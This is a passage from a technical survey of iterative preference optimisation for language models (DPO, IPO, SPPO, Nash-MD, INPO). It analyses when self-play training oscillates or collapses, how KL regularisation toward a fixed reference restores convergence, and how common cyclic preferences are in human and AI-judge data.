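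The experiments are small, with 400 training pairs, 100 test pairs and models of up to 1 billion parameters. With GPT-2 on dialogue data, the KL divergence per token was 0.87 for both P²O and IPO and 1.13 for DPO, while P²O ordered 54.7% of pairs correctly and DPO 56.0%. P²O did better than DPO in most of the nine comparisons across models and datasets, but on one dataset it did worse with both of the larger models (63% against 77%, and 73% against 80%). Without clipping, P²O's divergence rose to about 61. The same kind of collapse occurred with clipping when $K$ increased from 3 to 5, even though Liu and colleagues' theory puts the best value of $K$ at about 6.7.

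## Oscillation and collapse when a model trains on its own outputs

In iterative training, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, people or a preference model choose the better ones, and an update such as DPO or IPO produces the model for the next round. Developers often make the newest model the reference policy as well. Collecting new comparisons in every round avoids the repeated passes that push margins up on a fixed dataset, and it keeps the comparisons focused on the current model's responses rather than an earlier model's. Chen, He and colleagues cite several groups that got better results this way than with a fixed dataset. However, each round's objective depends on the policy that the previous round produced, so training can reach the exact optimum in every round and still never converge.

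### One round of IPO is one mirror descent step

Suppose that both responses in every pair come from a distribution $\mu$, that there are enough labels to determine every preference probability, and that the policy is tabular. Minimising the IPO loss then gives the solution described earlier, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by an exponential of its win rate against $\mu$. With $s = 1/\beta$ as the update strength, the factor for response $i$ is $\exp(s\,(P\mu)_i)$, up to normalisation. If the current policy $\pi_t$ supplies both the samples and the reference, the next policy is therefore

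$$\pi_{t+1,i}\;\propto\;\pi_{t,i}\,\exp\big(s\,(P\pi_t)_i\big).$$

This is mirror descent with step size $\eta = s$. The KL term now penalises distance from the latest policy instead of the original model, so it limits how far the policy moves in one round but not in total.

In the three-response game, suppose the policy gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. Against this policy, A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 46% and C wins 54%. With $s = 1$, one step changes the probabilities to 40.0%, 28.8% and 31.2%. A is above its uniform share of one third, but its probability barely changes because its win rate is exactly average. Probability moves from B to C instead, so the policy moves around the uniform policy rather than towards it. As C becomes more common, B starts to win more often, and as B then becomes more common, so does A.

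The policy spirals outwards instead of moving in a circle. The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so the three exponential factors multiply to $e^{1.5s}$. Normalisation then divides each probability by the average factor $Z$, which by Jensen's inequality exceeds $e^{s/2}$ unless all the win rates are equal. The product of the three probabilities therefore falls in every round. It is largest, at 1/27, for the uniform policy, so the policy moves away from uniform as the product tends to zero. Smaller steps slow the spiral, and the policy follows a closed loop only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

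Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning in *COMAL* to self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which fits each response's change in log-probability to its estimated win rate. In both iterative IPO and SPPO, the average policy converges but the latest policy diverges. In a three-response game they built, none of the existing algorithms they compared reached the Nash policy in the last iterate.

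### How fast deviations grow

Real pipelines often refresh the reference only partly, or mix new samples with older data. Chen and colleagues describe these choices with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $\alpha$, sets how closely the reference follows the current policy, and the second, $\lambda$, is the share of samples that come from the current policy. The remaining samples come from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$. The update becomes

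$$\log\pi_{t+1} = \alpha\log\pi_t + (1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + s\,P\mu_t + \text{constant},\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

A fixed reference corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, and plain mirror descent to $\alpha=\lambda=1$.

To see when the uniform policy is stable in the three-response game, let $\pi_t$ differ from it by a small vector $\delta$ and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ be uniform. Near the uniform policy, $\log\pi_t$ changes by $3\delta$ and the win rates change by $\lambda A\delta$, where $A$ is the preference matrix with one half subtracted from every entry. Converting logits back to probabilities divides these changes by 3, so the new deviation is

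$$\delta' = \alpha\,\delta + \frac{s\lambda}{3}A\,\delta.$$

The matrix $A$ turns any deviation through a right angle and multiplies its length by $\sqrt3\,a$, where $a$ is the majority's margin over one half. The new deviation is thus the sum of two perpendicular arrows. In terms of eigenvalues, the update multiplies deviations by $\alpha \pm i\,s\lambda a/\sqrt3$, and by Pythagoras they grow whenever

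$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2s^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $\alpha=s=\lambda=1$, the left side is 1.053 and deviations grow by about 2.6% a round. The policy circles the uniform policy once every 28 rounds, and its distance from uniform roughly doubles on each circuit. A deviation of 0.01 takes about 89 rounds to reach 0.1, so a short run could look stable. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for a single round of DPO, $s$ is 10 and deviations grow by a factor of 2.5 each round.

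If $\alpha = 1$, the condition holds for every positive $s$, $\lambda$ and $a$, so smaller steps and a larger share of old data only delay the divergence. If $\alpha$ is below 1, either change can restore stability.

Chen and colleagues also proved a condition under which the policy converges from any starting point, for any preference matrix:

$$\alpha+\frac{s\lambda}{2}\,\|A\|_2<1.$$

Here $\|A\|_2$ is the most that $A$ can stretch a vector, which in this game is $\sqrt3\,a$, or 0.69. The product $s\lambda$ therefore has two limits for each value of $\alpha$:

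| $\alpha$ | Convergence guaranteed if $s\lambda$ is below | Uniform policy unstable if $s\lambda$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.89 | 4.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1.89 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0 |

Between the two limits, small deviations die out, but the theorem does not cover large ones. Both limits are 2.4 times higher for the strongest cycle that consistent judges could produce ($a = 1/6$).

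The norm $\|A\|_2$ can grow in proportion to the number of responses, which limits the guarantee's use for language models. Measuring distance by the largest change in any logit removes this dependence. If no logit changes by more than $\delta$, the total change in the probabilities is at most $\delta$, and the win rates change by at most $\delta/2$. So $\alpha + s\lambda/2 < 1$ is also sufficient for convergence, however many responses there are. With a fixed reference and only on-policy samples, any $\beta$ above 0.5 guarantees convergence. This still assumes a tabular policy and an exact optimum in every round.

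### Why iterative DPO jumps between responses

DPO has no closed-form solution for a general preference matrix, but near the uniform policy it behaves like IPO with an update four times as strong. This is because IPO uses the win rate directly, while DPO fits scores that would produce that win rate, and near one half, each percentage point added to the win rate requires a 0.04 increase in the score difference. DPO's instability condition is therefore $\alpha^2+16a^2s^2\lambda^2/3\ge1$. With $\alpha=s=\lambda=1$, deviations in the running example grow by 36% per round, compared with 2.6% for IPO.

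The difference is even larger when the policy is far from uniform. Suppose the current policy gives A 99.9% of the time and B and C 0.05% each, and let $\beta = 0.1$. Nearly every informative comparison involves A. C usually beats A, A usually beats B, and B is almost never compared with C, so the round's data look like an ordinary ranking of C, then A, then B. The Bradley-Terry model fits this ranking well, scoring C 2.2 above A and A 2.2 above B. Dividing the score difference by $\beta$ raises the log-odds of C over A by about 22, so the next policy gives C more than 99.9999% of the time. An IPO update with the same $\beta$ would raise C only from 0.05% to 2.6%, because it uses the win-rate difference of 0.4 instead of the score difference of 2.2.

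With exact preference probabilities, the policy then stays near C until B overtakes it. B starts 44 units of log-probability behind C and gains 22 per round, so it catches up in two rounds. Later periods of dominance last longer, because each response falls further behind while another dominates.

With a finite number of samples, the policy may get stuck at C. After the jump to C, it gives A about once in 1.6 million responses and B far less often. A round of a few thousand samples would probably contain neither, so C would be compared only with itself. The policy would then collapse onto C instead of oscillating, with a duality gap of about 0.8.

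Chen and colleagues' sufficient condition for convergence is much stricter for DPO than for IPO. With three responses, a uniform $\pi_0$, a fixed reference and half the samples on-policy, the DPO condition requires $\beta$ to be above at least 72. In the running example, the uniform policy becomes unstable only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.46. The theorem shows that a stable range exists but gives little practical guidance on where that range ends.

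### Collapse without a cycle

A policy can also collapse when preferences are consistent. If a 60% majority prefers the first of two responses, that response's win rate is 0.1 higher than the second's against any opponent, so each round adds $0.1s$ to its log-odds. If the reference follows the policy completely, the first response reaches 99% probability after 46 rounds with $s = 1$ and after five with $s = 10$.

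When $\alpha$ is below 1, each round keeps only a fraction $\alpha$ of the lead from previous rounds, and the log-odds settle at $0.1s/(1-\alpha)$. For $s = 10$, the resulting probability is 73% with a fixed reference and 99.995% with $\alpha = 0.9$. More generally, when all samples are on-policy, any policy at which the update settles is an equilibrium of the regularised game with KL weight $\beta(1-\alpha)$. A reference that follows the policy with $\alpha = 0.9$ therefore cuts the effective KL weight to a tenth of $\beta$.

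Chen and colleagues proved a version of this for strongly transitive preferences. These have an order in which a response beats a distant rival at least as often as it beats a nearer one, and at least as often as the nearer one beats the distant one. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this. Their theorem also requires each response to do strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. If $\alpha = 1$, the policy converges to always giving the top response, and after some round its entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, falls at every step. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are below 1 and the reference is uniform, the top response's probability is eventually at least

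$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\frac{s\lambda\delta_0}{2(1-\alpha)}\big)-1},$$

where $\delta_0$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest difference between the win rates of neighbouring responses against $\pi_0$. The bound is loose. In the two-response example with $s = 10$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, it guarantees 60%, while the actual limit is 99.995%.

Always giving the majority's favourite is the Nash policy of the unregularised game, but it means that the 40% who prefer the second response would almost never see it. A developer who chose $\beta = 0.1$ to keep some of the reference policy's variety would have expected the favourite only 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that a more diverse reference cannot prevent this concentration, since its influence fades over the rounds. That claim is too strong when $\alpha$ is below 1, because the fixed reference enters again in every round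 and keeps its full weight in the limit. The policy can still concentrate if the preference term becomes large enough to outweigh the reference.

DPO concentrates the policy in the same way. When the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, DPO's optimum does not depend on which responses were sampled, so every round with a fixed reference gives the same policy. If the reference is reset to the latest policy after each round, each round adds the same reward again, and after $t$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(t\,r/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the initial reference. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are therefore equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.01$.

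Oscillation and collapse both become more likely as the reference follows the policy more closely, so the simplest remedy is to keep the reference fixed. Updating the reference can still help if training nearly solves the regularised game before each update, as in proximal-point methods.

### Simulations with human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on less tidy preferences, using the 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive matrices mentioned earlier. The ratings behind them come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored individual responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Chen and colleagues left out another 2,455 matrices that fitted neither description.

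They ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each matrix, starting from a uniform policy. On the cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillations grew with both $\alpha$ and $s\lambda$. This size also varied widely between matrices, so the threshold from the symmetric three-response game does not carry over directly to other cycles. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising $\alpha$ or $s\lambda$ drove the entropy of the final policy close to zero.

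In simulations that varied the parameters separately, a larger share of on-policy samples slightly increased the final entropy, although Chen and colleagues' theory had suggested the opposite. They had proved that, under certain conditions, sampling good responses more often widens the gaps between them in a single round of IPO. These conditions hold, for example, in a Bradley-Terry model with a few good responses well above a long tail of poor ones. The simulations suggest that this effect is weaker than those of $s$ and $\alpha$, at least with four responses.

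Convergence, collapse and oscillation all still occurred when the exact probabilities in two example matrices were replaced with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair, but the timing and size of strong oscillations differed between samples. Averaging such runs can hide the oscillations, because one run's peaks cancel another's troughs.

These simulations use tables with four probabilities instead of language models. They also provide little evidence of how common cycles are. The dataset contains no direct comparisons between responses, and the cycles arise only because the quality being compared changes at random from one pair to the next.

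### Overconfident labels on similar responses

Errors in the labels can also destabilise iterative training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, studied SPPO with PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. In each round, the language model writes five responses to a prompt and PairRM estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then uses the responses with the highest and lowest scores. For each, the target for the change in log-probability is

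$$s\Big(\hat P-\frac12\Big),$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate. They found that PairRM often gives extreme win rates to responses that mean nearly the same thing. The update then pushes hard to separate two texts between which there is little to choose, and the model may learn superficial cues or noise.

The size of the targets makes this worse. Their setting corresponds to $s = 1000$, so a response with an estimated win rate of 0.95 has a target of 450. To reach that target, training would have to multiply the response's probability by $e^{450}$. Training presumably stops far short of such targets, in which case the learning rate and the number of training steps limit the update more than the formula does.

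S-SPPO shrinks the target when the responses are similar. It measures their similarity $S$ from 0 to 1 with a small text-embedding model and replaces $\hat P$ with

$$\hat P_c=\frac12+(1-S)\Big(\hat P-\frac12\Big).$$

At a similarity of 0.95, the win rate of 0.95 becomes 0.5225 and the target falls from 450 to 22.5. A second term in the loss pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart to keep them distinguishable.

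Both methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave these scores after each of three rounds. Arena-Hard consists of difficult open-ended prompts, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length.

| Test | SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 | S-SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 31.7, 35.2, 38.8 | 31.3, 37.1, 41.0 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 31.0, 30.1, 29.8 | 30.0, 30.6, 31.5 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.01, 7.97, 7.93 | 8.03, 8.21, 8.22 |

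The decline on Arena-Hard, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe as a severe collapse, was only 1.2 points, and SPPO's AlpacaEval score kept rising. With Mistral-7B, SPPO improved from round to round on all three tests. The evidence for their diagnosis is moderate. With a different AI judge from the one used in the table, shrinking the targets without the second term raised the final AlpacaEval score from 44.8% to 46.2%, and making both changes raised it to 47.5%. Overconfident labels therefore seem to reduce performance somewhat, but the experiments do not show that they cause policies to diverge.

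In the running example, the correction would slow the spiral without stopping it. If every pair of responses had a similarity of 0.5, the margin $a$ would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and deviations would grow by 0.7% a round instead of 2.6%. This fits the theory in *S-SPPO*, which guarantees convergence only for the average policy. The paper also bounds how much the second term can raise an opponent's win rate at equilibrium, but at the default settings that bound is 2, which is uninformative because no win rate can exceed 1.

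### How common cyclic preferences are

The Bradley-Terry model can fail without any majority cycle, so evidence against it is not necessarily evidence for oscillation. Xing (2026) gives an exact test of the model in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Scores that reproduce all the preference probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds of those probabilities sum to zero around every loop of responses. The running example fails this test because each step contributes 2.2, which gives a sum of 6.6.

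The log-odds around a loop can have a nonzero sum simply because some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing describes three responses where A is truly best and C worst, and the majority prefers the better response in every pair. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, because judges readily notice what is wrong with C only when they see it beside B. The sum around the loop is 2, and a fitted Bradley-Terry model wrongly ranks B above A. The Nash policy still always gives A, because A beats both other responses, and there is no preference cycle for the policy to follow.

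Xing applied this idea to 15,001 decisive human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes covered 74 pairings of 32 models. The part of the signal that no scores can represent was 4.2%, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The excess is small and may not reflect any individual's preferences, since pooling votes across prompts and people can itself create cycles. The result also concerns whole models rather than responses to the same prompt.

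Labels from AI judges contain more direct evidence of cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found inconsistent three-way judgements at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo throughout, perhaps because it could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases instead. GPT-4-Turbo generally became less consistent as the models it compared became closer in quality. This matters for iterative training, where the responses being compared usually come from the same model and are likely to be close in quality.

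*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also lists near ties among the common sources of cycles in preference datasets, along with subjective questions and disagreements between groups of annotators. The project still trains a Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to noisy, partly cyclic preferences. If most cycles come from near ties, their margins should be small. At $a = 0.05$, with $\alpha = s = \lambda = 1$, deviations would grow by only 0.04% per round.

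Another way to look for cycles is to train a preference model that can represent them and see whether it predicts better. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a cyclic part to the usual difference in scores:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=r_i-r_j+v_i^{\top}Wv_j.$$

Each response has a score $r$ and a vector $v$, and the matrix $W$ satisfies $W^{\top}=-W$, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the term containing $W$. On artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, models with both the score and the vector term first learned which response dominates, at about 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle. Huang and colleagues built these cycles from human-style ratings by changing which quality was compared from pair to pair, much as in the HelpSteer simulations.

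The gains were small on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to identify the best of four responses. With Gemma-2B, the combined model averaged 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best purely cyclic model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. Even these gains may not come from cycles. For the cyclic part to contain no ordinary ranking information, the vectors should average to zero. Huang and colleagues found that they did not, and acknowledge that this part may capture some of the ranking too. The benchmark also does not test for cycles directly, since a single score per response is enough to identify the best one.

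Cycles in real preference data therefore seem to be mostly weak, at least among the small sets of responses studied. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that some cycle is very likely among a large number of responses, but many such cycles would be harmless. If one response beats all others, mirror descent with small enough steps converges to it, even when some of the others form a cycle. Oscillation requires a cycle among the best responses, and none of these studies measures how often that happens.

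## Regularisation toward a fixed reference policy

Mirror descent circles in a cyclic game because no force pulls the policy back toward the centre. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy supplies one. For the regularised game, the mirror descent update is

$$\log\pi_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\log\pi_t + \eta\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta P\pi_t + \text{constant}.$$

Each update moves the log-probabilities a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the way back to the reference, then shifts probability toward responses that beat the current policy. In the notation of the previous section, $\alpha = 1-\eta\beta$, $s=\eta$ and $\lambda=1$. The update can converge only to the regularised equilibrium, so the step size affects whether training converges, but not the point it converges to.

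### From a growing spiral to a shrinking one

In the three-response game, a small deviation $\delta$ from the uniform policy becomes $(1-\eta\beta)\delta + \frac{\eta}{3}A\delta$ after one update. The two parts are perpendicular, as before, so the squared growth factor is

$$(1-\eta\beta)^2 + \frac{\eta^2a^2}{3},$$

which is below 1 exactly when $\eta\,(\beta^2 + a^2/3) < 2\beta$.

With $a = 0.4$, $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the squared factor is 0.863, so deviations shrink by 7% per update. The policy still circles the uniform policy about once every 25 updates, but each circuit cuts its distance from uniform to a sixth. With $\beta = 0.01$, the squared factor is 1.033, and the policy spirals outward unless $\eta$ is below about 0.37.

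Smaller steps help here because the inward pull is proportional to $\eta$ and the outward drift to $\eta^2$. Without the penalty there is no inward pull, so no step size in the previous section was small enough. But a weak penalty makes training slow. At the best step size for each, cutting a deviation to a hundredth of its size takes 54 updates with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 4,900 with $\beta = 0.01$.

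### Strong monotonicity

This calculation covers one game and small deviations. The general argument uses a property called strong monotonicity. Let

$$F(\pi) = \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - P\pi,$$

with one entry per response, so that mirror descent moves the log-probabilities in the direction $-F(\pi)$. The game is strongly monotone if there is a constant $c>0$ such that, for every two policies,

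$$\big(F(\pi)-F(\pi')\big)\cdot(\pi-\pi') \;\ge\; c\,\|\pi-\pi'\|^2.$$

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, expand this product for preference games. The preference term $(\pi-\pi')^{\top}P(\pi-\pi')$ is zero because $P_{ij}+P_{ji}=1$ and the entries of $\pi-\pi'$ sum to zero. This leaves $\beta\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi') + \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)]$. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least $\beta$ times the squared $\ell_1$ distance between the policies, so $c=\beta$.

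Now let $\pi'$ be the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, $F$ has the same value for every response and drops out of the product, so the inequality means that $-F(\pi)$ points at least partly toward the equilibrium from everywhere. With infinitely small steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium would shrink at a rate of at least $\beta$. If $\beta = 0$, the product is exactly zero, and such steps would leave the divergence unchanged.

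The cancellation depends on the payoff being an average win rate. Horwitz and colleagues study players whose payoff also depends on the spread of outcomes, such as rare but severe failures. The preference part then no longer cancels completely, and the penalty has to outweigh what remains.

### How small the steps must be

In *COMAL*, Liu and colleagues turned strong monotonicity into a step-size rule for any preference matrix and any number of responses. If

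$$\eta \le \frac{\beta}{\beta^2+\tfrac12},$$

each update multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at most $1-\eta\beta/2$. This is linear convergence of the last iterate. The limit is 0.196 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.020 for $\beta = 0.01$, whereas the three-response game tolerates steps of 3.16 and 0.37. The gap is partly the cost of generality, though the larger figures guarantee only that small deviations die out.

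The rule also improves on the previous section's condition $\alpha + s\lambda/2<1$, which here requires $\beta > 0.5$ however small the steps are. That condition allows for the change in win rates pushing the policy straight outwards. Strong monotonicity uses the fact that the push is sideways, so it covers every positive $\beta$.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proposed a variant of mirror descent called Nash-MD, which changes the opponent. Each update starts by forming a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy,

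$$\tilde\pi_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta}.$$

It then multiplies each response's probability under the mixture by an exponential of its win rate against the mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1,i}\propto\tilde\pi_{t,i}\exp\big(\eta\,(P\tilde\pi_t)_i\big).$$

Regularised mirror descent starts from the same mixture but uses win rates against $\pi_t$. Munos and colleagues proved that

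$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t) + 2\eta^2,$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the regularised equilibrium. The first term on the right is the inward pull and the second is the cost of taking a finite step.

With a constant step size, this bound levels off at $2\eta/\beta$ instead of reaching zero. The error itself also remains, because a fixed point of Nash-MD is a best response to the mixture rather than to itself. When $\eta\beta=1$, the mixture is the reference policy, and every update returns the same best response to it. The step size must therefore shrink for the error to reach zero. With $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, the divergence after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. For $\beta=0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates.

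In the three-response game, Nash-MD has a squared growth factor of $(1-\eta\beta)^2(1+\eta^2a^2/3)$. With $\beta=0.01$, the largest stable step is 0.377 instead of 0.374, so the new opponent makes almost no difference. With $\beta=0.1$, the new opponent helps more, because every step up to the maximum of 10 is stable.

Munos and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the mixture. They point out that the guaranteed last-iterate convergence speed of MTPO, which uses the regularised mirror descent update, depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model. Their bound for the mixture does not include this probability. The later rate in *COMAL* does not either, so plain mirror descent with small steps now has a guarantee at least as good as the mixture's.

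Sampling exactly from the mixture is infeasible for a language model, because normalising it means summing over all possible texts. Munos and colleagues' practical version draws one response from the current policy and another from an approximate mixture. It then updates the current policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$\Pr(y\succ y')-\tfrac12-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

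Munos and colleagues made the reference policy's share of the mixture a free setting and tested different values on summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A share of 0.125 beat all 13 other models, including pure self-play (59% of comparisons) and training against the fixed starting model (84%). Results at larger shares were uneven, with 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 winning 50%, 55% and 50% of comparisons against self-play. They did not tune the methods, and they presented the experiment as an illustration rather than a ranking.

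### INPO

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoids the mixture altogether. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes pairs of responses and a preference model picks the winner of each pair. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - (1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

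This is the IPO loss, but its reference policy is a blend of the fixed reference and the latest policy. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives iterative IPO, which diverges in cyclic games, and setting $\eta\beta = 1$ gives IPO with a fixed reference and fresh samples.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the exact minimiser of the loss is the regularised mirror descent update. The update depends on win rates, but the loss uses only wins and losses. This works because each response is compared with a random draw from $\pi_t$, so its results average out to its win rate against $\pi_t$. By contrast, SPPO has to estimate that win rate from many comparisons per response.

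Their last-iterate theorem uses the same shrinking steps as Nash-MD and gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)\le\frac{32\,C^2}{\beta^2(T+1)},\qquad C=\max(B\beta,1).$$

The theorem assumes that $|\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ has a finite bound $B$ that holds for every response throughout training. Zhou and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues do not verify this assumption, and that verifying it is not straightforward. The assumption implies that the policy stays close to the reference throughout training, which is much of what a stability theorem should prove.

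The gap can be closed for exact tabular updates. Each update multiplies the largest difference between any two responses' values of $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by $1-\eta\beta$ and adds at most $\eta$, because win rates differ by at most 1. This difference starts at zero, so it never exceeds $1/\beta$. Both policies sum to one, so at least one log-ratio is at or above zero and at least one is at or below it, which gives $B \le 1/\beta$ and $C = 1$. The rule in *COMAL* does not need the assumption either, and gives a linear rate. The objection still applies to neural networks, where training on a finite sample does not fix the probabilities of responses outside it.

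Practitioners also form pairs differently from how the theory assumes. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and used a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons to find the best and the worst. Training on that pair gives a clearer signal than training on a random pair, but the results no longer average to win rates.

The step sizes used in practice are also far outside the proved range. In one INPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues used the equivalent of $\eta=500$ and $\beta\approx0.0007$. The proved limit on $\eta$ at that $\beta$ is about 0.0013. With these settings, a symmetric three-way preference cycle with majorities of only 50.3% would make training unstable if every round reached its exact optimum. A few passes over each batch presumably move the policy much less than reaching the optimum would.

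Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and found that the KL term raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 41.6% to 42.6% and its Arena-Hard score from 36.5% to 37.8%. Three rounds are too few to reveal slow cycling, so these gains are better evidence that staying near the reference improves answers than that it prevents cycling.

### Other penalties

Nash-MD and INPO build the usual penalty, the reverse KL $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, into the update itself, which makes it hard to replace. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead add a separate penalty to the SPPO loss, so the penalty can use any measure of distance from the reference. They compared the reverse KL with the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. The reverse KL mainly penalises responses that the reference rarely gives, while the forward KL penalises abandoning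 responses that the reference does give.

In models based on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, a stronger forward KL penalty shortened responses, while a reverse KL penalty raised the raw win rate. Combining the two worked best on Mistral-7B, raising the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.5% with unregularised SPPO to 35.4%. The best penalty for Llama raised its score from 38.8% to 43.7%, but a Gemma model gained only 1.3 points.

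Tang and colleagues' last-iterate theorem requires $\eta\le\beta$ and a penalty that curves at least as strongly as the negative entropy, $\sum_i\pi_i\log\pi_i$. The reverse KL meets this curvature requirement, but the forward KL curves too weakly wherever two responses have both become more probable than under the reference. Adding some reverse KL restores the required curvature, and the strength of the reverse part then sets the limit on $\eta$. The theorem therefore covers the combination that worked best on Mistral, but not the forward KL alone.

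### Preferences that are nearly additive

The rule in *COMAL* allows for the worst preference matrix. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, proved a rate that improves when preferences are simpler. Approximate each win rate $P_{ij}$ by a sum $f_i+g_j$ of one number for each response, and let $D$ be the largest error of the best such approximation. In their algorithm, an opponent first plays its best regularised response to the current policy, and the policy then takes a mirror descent step against that opponent. In the present notation, each update divides the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at least $1+\eta\beta$, provided that

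$$\eta\le\frac{\beta}{D^2}.$$

The three-response game has no additive part, so $D = a = 0.4$. With $\beta=0.1$ the step limit is 0.625, and 76 updates are enough to cut the divergence to a hundredth of its initial value. The rule in *COMAL* guarantees the same reduction after about 470 updates, although each of its updates trains one policy instead of two.

The gain is much larger for mild, consistent preferences. For example, if three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, each beats the next-best one 62% of the time and the best beats the worst 73% of the time. In this case $D$ is at most 0.014 and the step limit exceeds 500. Koriyama and Liang also proved that when $D<\beta$, the policy does not need to be kept close to its previous version and can play its best regularised response each time.

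This is encouraging if cycles in real preferences are mostly weak, as the evidence so far suggests. But $D$ measures departure from additivity, which can occur without cycles. Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 5 and 10 contain no cycle, yet they give a $D$ of at least 0.16 because win rates cannot exceed 100%. $D$ also depends on the worst case among all responses the reference could produce, so one strong cycle among rare, poor answers is enough to make it large.

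A developer would need to know $D$ to choose the step size. Koriyama and Liang show that the largest imbalance around any three responses determines $D$ to within a factor of three, but checking every triple of a language model's responses is impossible. Their algorithm also requires samples from a geometric mixture, as Nash-MD does.

### The regularised equilibrium can lose

All these methods target the regularised equilibrium, but the three-response game cannot show how far that equilibrium is from the Nash policy. Liu and colleagues used a less symmetric game in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, so the cycle runs in the opposite direction to the earlier one. The Nash policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, while the reference policy gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

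Liu and colleagues ran INPO on this game with $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, slightly above the proved limit. The policy converged, but not to the Nash policy. Solving the equilibrium equation gives probabilities of 27.5%, 28.0% and 44.5%, and an opponent who always answers C beats this policy 52.9% of the time.

Such a loss is unavoidable. Rearranging the equilibrium equation shows that the win rate of response $i$ against the regularised equilibrium is

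$$\frac12+\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right).$$

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratios, so unless the equilibrium equals the reference policy, some response has a log-ratio above the average and wins more than half the time. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the loss but slows training:

| $\beta$ | Equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C | Best opponent's win rate | Step-size limit proved in *COMAL* | Updates that guarantee a hundredfold cut in KL divergence |
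|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5%, 47.1%, 34.4% | 63.3% | 0.67 | 12 |
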